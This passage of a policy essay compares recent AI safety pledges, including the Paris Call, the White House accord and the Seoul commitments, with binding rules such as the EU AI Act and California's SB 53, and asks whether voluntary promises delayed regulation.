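| **Published test results** in a common format, with a shared public repository | Covers only non-sensitive findings | Whether the repository exists and who contributes to it |
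| **Incident warnings** between companies and governments | Signatories recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring a new mechanism | Very little until they agree on what counts as an incident |
| **Whistleblower channels** run by governments | Concerns must be about systemic risks and have reasonable grounds | Whether each government has opened a channel, and whether it protects people who use it |

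The shutdown promise is perhaps the most valuable, because it covers internal models, which outsiders usually can't test. A demonstration would show that the shutdown mechanism worked when it was tested, but not that the company would use it when a shutdown was expensive.

The governments also published slightly different texts. In the Dutch copy and the French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that immediate results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". In the Canadian version, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the list ends at risk management. This may be a drafting slip, or negotiators may have added or removed verification late in the process. Even the versions that mention verification do not specify what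 anyone would verify, who would do it or by when.

The lists of signatories differ too. Canada lists six states, namely Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government lists those six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Canada lists ten companies, while the Dutch government lists nine, leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. If every name on either list is correct, nine states and ten companies have signed. Canada's list is open to new endorsements, according to its page, so some states may have joined a few hours later.

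Britain's signature would have some value as a signal, because in February 2025 it refused to sign a similar declaration at an earlier AI summit in Paris, complaining of a lack of "practical clarity" (Taipei Times (2025)). It now wants to take international AI standards to the 2027 meeting of the G20 group of large economies, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

The absentees from the Paris Call matter more than the signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord.

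CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk and no deadlines, so a company could release a very dangerous model without breaking an agreed limit, and a signatory could do nothing for two years without missing a deadline. Defenders can answer that a few governments and companies could hardly have agreed on common limits in one day of talks, and that the framework they promised might contain some. But that framework has no deadline either.

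### What grew out of the earlier pledges

Some of the vague promises of 2023 and 2024 led to real checks. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release, and Britain opened an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. But in April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the institute access before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. By the end of that year, the British institute and its new American counterpart had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

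Going from a loose promise to working tests took about a year, much faster than anything in nuclear arms control. The companies could still refuse, and the tests covered only what they chose to submit. Work on the tools also partly preceded the pledge. In April 2023, six months before the summit, Britain set aside £100 million for a government AI team, which became the institute. So the British case supports building the tools alongside the rules at least as well as it supports putting rules first.

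The Seoul summit also produced an international network of testing institutes, whose joint exercises have since shown that small differences in how two teams set up the same test can change a model's score. This matters because two governments can't hold a company to a common limit if their tests give different results. The Paris signatories want the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to help make results more comparable.

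Binding rules also followed, through an executive order that President Biden's officials were already preparing when the seven companies signed in July 2023. Biden issued the order just over three months later, and it required developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

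California's law has survived longer. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies promised nearly the same in Seoul, but without the fines. A company may still avoid liability by rewriting its framework to suit itself, but quietly ignoring the framework is now illegal. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in already cites the law.

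It's hard to say how much credit the pledges deserve for this. California's legislators might have asked for published safety policies anyway, since a few companies had them before Seoul. But the pledge made it difficult for those companies to argue that such a policy was impossible or too expensive to write. Nothing similar has happened yet with the 2026 pledges, which are only weeks old.

### A law that arrived before its standards

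The European Union began with a binding rule, the AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and imposed duties in stages. From August 2026, companies would have to manage risks, use suitable data and ensure human oversight for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit.

These duties are broad, and companies would normally rely on technical standards to know how to meet them. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline by a wide margin, partly because many experts had to agree on tests for a technology that kept changing.

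Without the standards, neither companies nor inspectors would have a settled way to establish whether a company had met its legal duty. In July 2025, dozens of European chief executives called for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other guidance. The duties would start by December 2027 for most high-risk uses, a delay of up to 16 months, and by August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, a year later than planned. The EU finalised the package in the summer of 2026, deferring parts of the Act (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

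This case supports people who want the tools first. Legislators set a deadline on the assumption that the tools would be ready, and it was postponed when they weren't. The lack of tools also gave companies that disliked the law a respectable reason to ask for a delay. But the chief executives had other complaints, and the Commission was worried about European competitiveness, so some deadlines might have slipped even if the standards had been finished.

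But the law did get people to start writing standards, as the rules-first view predicts. The delay is also shorter than the decades governments took to strengthen nuclear safeguards, and it was public, so people have little reason to believe that companies are already meeting the postponed duties.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, did start on time, in August 2025. Official standards for these models were not ready either, so independent experts drafted a code of practice. It was due in May and appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

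Under the code, developers of the most capable models send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They must also use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. These exceptions are loopholes, but a developer has to say which one applies and why, whereas the Paris Call requires outside testing only "where appropriate". A workable substitute for a standard could therefore be written in about a year. The code mostly sets out what developers must do and report, which is much easier to write down than how to measure whether a model is safe.

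### Did anybody relax?

No published survey seems to have asked people whether an AI pledge made them feel safer or less interested in regulation. General polls offer only weak evidence. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. The pledges might have contributed, but so might two years of using chatbots without much going wrong. Despite any gain in trust, 80 per cent of respondents to another 2025 Gallup poll wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly.

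Several official statements show that the signatories wanted to raise confidence. According to the White House accord, the four layers would give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". Zuckerberg also stressed the need for such confidence at the White House (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*).

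After the Paris meeting, Macron went further in a post that Stanciuc reproduces. He wrote that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, and described the aim as AI whose safety would be guaranteed by everyone's commitment. The post left out the qualifiers on outside testing and gave no indication that Google, Meta and the United States had declined to sign. John Kerry had similarly overstated what inspectors had achieved in Syria, but Macron had no inspectors' reports to rely on.

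An attempt to reassure people doesn't prove that they felt reassured, and campaigners did not. In 2023 the Center for Democracy and Technology called the White House commitments "only a first step", and the Electronic Privacy Information Center considered voluntary promises insufficient, as Common Dreams reported. Critics responded just as quickly in 2026. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

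Anthropic was blunter with investors than with the public. It was preparing to sell shares around the time Amodei signed the accord, and in its prospectus it warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of real-world harm from errors, misalignment or security flaws in its models. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, which gives them a strong reason to disclose such risks, but nobody faces a comparable penalty for an optimistic sentence in a voluntary accord.

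Legislators are the most important group, because legislation is the precaution that false confidence is most likely to hold back. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, but it was deadlocked before the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed fast-changing technology and a lack of consensus, and Trump already opposed new rules. State legislatures have kept passing their own laws. Opponents of federal legislation can cite the accord, and it may have helped them a little, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's vote.

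Britain comes a bit closer to being a case where voluntary cooperation delayed binding rules. Before the Bletchley summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that his government would not "rush to regulate" and would first build the ability to understand and test advanced models. The Labour party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Cooperation from the companies may have made legislation seem less urgent. But ministers also wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington, which would probably have been enough to delay a bill anyway.

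The evidence that AI pledges have caused false confidence is thin, as it is for most arms control. If the effect exists, the White House accord is most likely to show it. A president signed the accord and most of the leading American developers joined, and Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation most when a whole industry joined. A poll that asked the same people about a federal AI law before and after 29 September 2026 would have helped test for the effect.

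### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum for discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states met in Geneva that summer for the forum's first session, with the panel's first report available to them.

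Guterres' request includes a date and some form of independent check, which the White House accord and the Paris Call wholly or partly lack. The rules would come before most of the verification tools, so a framework agreed by November 2027 could not depend on checks of what data centres are computing. It could cover registers of large data centres, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

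Governments took about as long to settle the inspections for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they had already agreed on the rule and could draw on experienced inspectors.
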